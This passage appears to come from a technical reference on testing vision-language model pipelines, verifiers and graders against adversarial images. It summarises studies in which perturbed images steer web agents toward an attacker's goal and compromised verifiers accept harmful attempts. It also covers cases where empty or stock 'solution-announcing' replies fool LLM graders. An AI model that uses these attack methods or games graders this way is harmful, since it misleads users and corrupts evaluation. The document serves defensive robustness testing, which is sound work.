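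Three further controls are easy to add: swapping the order of the candidates, hiding the names of the models, and running the whole pipeline several times. For each, it helps to report how often the final answer changes as well as the average accuracy, because the average can stay the same while many individual answers change.

Measuring small differences reliably also requires enough questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 45%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way. Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty from the models' randomness, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

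Averaging over attempts can understate the risk from an attacker who can retry. If a randomised defence fails on 20% of attempts, independently, an attacker with five attempts succeeds at least once 67% of the time. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) ran up to five rounds of attack on each image and kept the lowest score, which is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### What an adaptive attacker knows

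An adaptive test assumes that the attacker knows the full pipeline, including the VLMs, the changes made to the image, the verifier's prompt and the rule for combining outputs. Without such a test, a defence may seem strong only because the attack was not designed to defeat it. For example, cropping alone did not protect VALD against an attack designed to withstand cropping.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who can use the VLM's gradients but knows nothing about the defence from one who knows both. *SmoothShift* makes the same distinction for a defence that slightly smooths an image and then shifts, rotates or rescales it. Attacks worked best when the shift at test time matched the one the attacker had prepared for. An attacker who prepared for many random versions of the defence partly overcame it, but accuracy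 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, stayed above that of the undefended model.

Neither defence includes a verifier. To defeat a whole pipeline, an attacker must mislead a VLM and also get the wrong answer to win the vote or persuade the verifier, and to pass any detection check. Robustness to a dishonest VLM also needs an adaptive test. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attacker who controls one candidate, doesn't know the others, and prepares against simulated ones.

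An attack that isn't adapted to the defence can still be informative if it differs from those in the original tests. Chen, Ouyang and Wu retested DPS, which gives a VLM hints from three crops, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On VQAv2, DPS lowered clean accuracy from 76.4% to 70.7%. Under an attack with a budget of 2/255, accuracy was 35.5% with DPS and 36.3% without it. These results are compatible with the better ones in the original tests, which used stronger VLMs and mostly images with false text written on them.

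### Has anyone attacked the VLMs and the verifier together?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have altered an image to mislead several VLMs and their verifier or aggregator together, and then reported the accuracy of the final VQA answer. Wang and colleagues attacked only judges. Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked a separate verifier but kept the VLM's answer fixed. *PDA* tested an attacker who prepared for the changed questions, but doesn't explain how that attack handled the model that combines the replies.

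*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest test, which uses agents that act on web pages. In its 200 tasks, an attacker, such as a seller on a shopping site, can alter one product image by at most 16/256 per pixel. The image covers less than 5% of the page. The attacker tries to make the agent do something specific, such as add the product to the cart or report the wrong colour.

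The basic agent was GPT-4o with captions from a smaller open model. Wu and colleagues then added one of two kinds of verifier. An evaluator reads the agent's whole attempt and either accepts it or writes advice for a second attempt. A value function scores several proposed actions so that the system can choose one. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded (in per cent):

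| What the attack reached | With an evaluator | With a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, no verifier present | 31 | 31 |
| Agent but not the verifier | 25 | 26 |
| Verifier but not the agent | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 36 | 38 |

Adding a verifier made the system safer if the attack didn't reach the verifier, but less safe if it did. The attacked verifier accepted more of the harmful attempts, and some of its advice pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal on the second attempt.

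The increases from 31% to 36% and 38% are about 10 and 14 tasks out of 200, so they may be partly chance. The attack was also weaker than it could have been, because Wu and colleagues simulated each case by giving each component either a clean caption or one from the attacked captioning model, and didn't prepare an image against the evaluator itself. But the evaluator could order a second attempt, which gave the attacker an extra opportunity that a verifier of VQA answers usually wouldn't.

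The design carries over well to VQA. A tester can choose the clean or the attacked image separately for the VLMs and for the verifier, which makes four combinations. Wu and colleagues also found that the attacker's message appeared in 92% of the captions, but the basic agent carried out the attacker's goal on only 31% of tasks. A VQA test could similarly measure each step by recording how often each VLM gives the attacker's answer and how often the verifier then selects it.

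Wu and colleagues' results with one defence show why the attacker's knowledge matters. The defence captioned each image separately with the agent's own model and overrode any text that conflicted with the caption, which reduced the original attack's success almost to zero. But an attack aimed at that model put the attacker's message into 38% of its captions, so they give 38% as the upper limit on success against this defence.

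*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) has a useful design for text-only systems. Its pipeline includes a reviewer, a critic, a summariser and a final validator. The study introduces each attack at one boundary between components, in increasingly strong versions, and measures how far it lowers task performance and whether the pipeline recovers. It also changes the underlying model while keeping the architecture fixed, to separate the model's weaknesses from the architecture's.

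### The grader makes mistakes too

The grader is the program or model that marks the final answer against an answer key. It differs from the pipeline's verifier, which has no key. If the grader marks a share $a$ of wrong answers as right and a share $b$ of right answers as wrong, the measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = A(1-b) + (1-A)\,a.$$

With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, the invented pipeline's measured accuracy falls from 0.79 to 0.48, a loss of 0.31 instead of the true 0.36. If the attack also produces wrong answers that the grader accepts more often, so that $a$ rises to 0.40 on attacked images, the measured accuracy under attack is 0.65 and the measured loss is only 0.14.

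Exact match takes little compute, gives repeatable results, and suits multiple-choice answers. It is too strict for open answers, since it rejects "twenty past ten" when the key has "10:20". Embedding similarity allows for different wording but can miss a small factual error. Kadvil and colleagues used it both to detect attacks and to grade captions, so an error that gets past VALD's detector may also barely lower the caption's score.

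A language model used as a grader can recognise that two different phrases give the same time, but it adds errors of its own. It shouldn't be the same model as the pipeline's verifier, because the two would share mistakes. *VisInject* (2026) calculates the string similarity between a VLM's replies to the clean and attacked images, and also has a language model rate the attack's influence on the answer from none to complete. It stores the ratings so others can repeat the analysis without calling the grader again. Both methods measure change rather than correctness, so testing accuracy still requires an answer key.

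### CompassVerifier and VerifierBench

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built a test for graders called VerifierBench. They collected more than 1.3 million text answers from over 50 models on 15 datasets and reduced them in three steps:

1. Three small language models marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the answers on which all three agreed.
2. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, marked the rest several times with different prompts. Answers on which it was consistent went into the training data.
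3. People marked the answers that were still in dispute, and most of the valuable cases went into the test.

Each answer is labeled correct, incorrect or invalid. Invalid answers include truncated or endlessly repeated text, refusals, and answers to faulty questions. The test leaves out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear tolerance.

Liu and colleagues also trained their own graders, the CompassVerifier models. The table gives average results (in per cent) over mathematics, general reasoning, knowledge and science, with invalid answers counted as incorrect:

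| Grader | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 69.8 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 87.7 |

These accuracies are lower than a grader would reach on ordinary answers, because the selection removed the easy cases. CompassVerifier also had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection. On the hard part of VerifyBench, a separate test with a similar name, CompassVerifier's 32-billion-parameter version still scored 89.7%, compared with 81.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

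The wording of the grading prompt also affects results. On the same hard questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored about 15 points lower when Liu and colleagues replaced their own prompt with VerifyBench's. Researchers who grade two pipelines with different prompts could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for a difference in robustness.

General models were particularly poor at recognising invalid answers. This could matter in an attack test, where a VLM may return broken text. None of the test answers concerned images, but a grader with an answer key doesn't usually need the image.

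### Answers with no content

Some graders accept replies that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) noticed this when a model in training began to produce very short replies that its grader kept rewarding. They then tested ten replies without answers on five text-only datasets. Some were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The grader received the question, the correct answer and one of these replies.

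The last two columns give the share of these replies that each grader accepted, on average and for the worst combination of reply and dataset (all in per cent):

| Grader | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
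| Llama 3 70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

A model's accuracy on ordinary answers barely predicted how often it accepted empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o on VerifyBench but accepted more than four times as many empty replies. Robustness also didn't consistently improve with size. In the Qwen family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined good accuracy with relatively few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models had more.

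Reasoning step by step and voting over five judgments lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked better for mathematics, reducing Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and graders often need the question to judge such answers.

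Training was the most effective remedy. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The grader trained on this data, Master-RM-7B, rejected nearly all the empty replies, including kinds that weren't in its training data, and agreed with people about as often as GPT-4o did.

These graders date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. The results also don't transfer directly to a pipeline's verifier, which has no answer key and may be comparing an empty reply with real candidates. A verifier that judges candidates one at a time is probably more likely to accept an empty reply than one that compares them. Adding an empty candidate to the test is an easy way to check.

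### A test protocol

The following protocol is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard:

1. Before testing, state what the attacker wants, knows and can change for each component, and fix the perturbation budget and the number of attempts.
2. Run the same questions with clean and attacked images, and save every candidate, score and final answer.
3. Report coverage, selection accuracy and accuracy on contested questions. If the aggregator writes new answers, report how often it is right on covered and uncovered questions instead of selection accuracy.
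4. Compare the pipeline with the best single VLM, a majority vote, the verifier without the image and with a blank one, ideal selection, and a rival of equal cost.
5. Give the clean and attacked images separately to the VLMs and the verifier, in all four combinations.
6. Let an attacker who knows the whole pipeline target the VLMs, the verifier and both together, and count a question as lost if any attempt succeeds. Test a dishonest VLM separately.
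7. Repeat the runs with the candidates reordered and the model names hidden, and give margins of error.
8. Grade with a model that the pipeline doesn't use. Check a random sample by hand, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did for their grader, with separate error rates for clean and attacked images, and include some empty replies.
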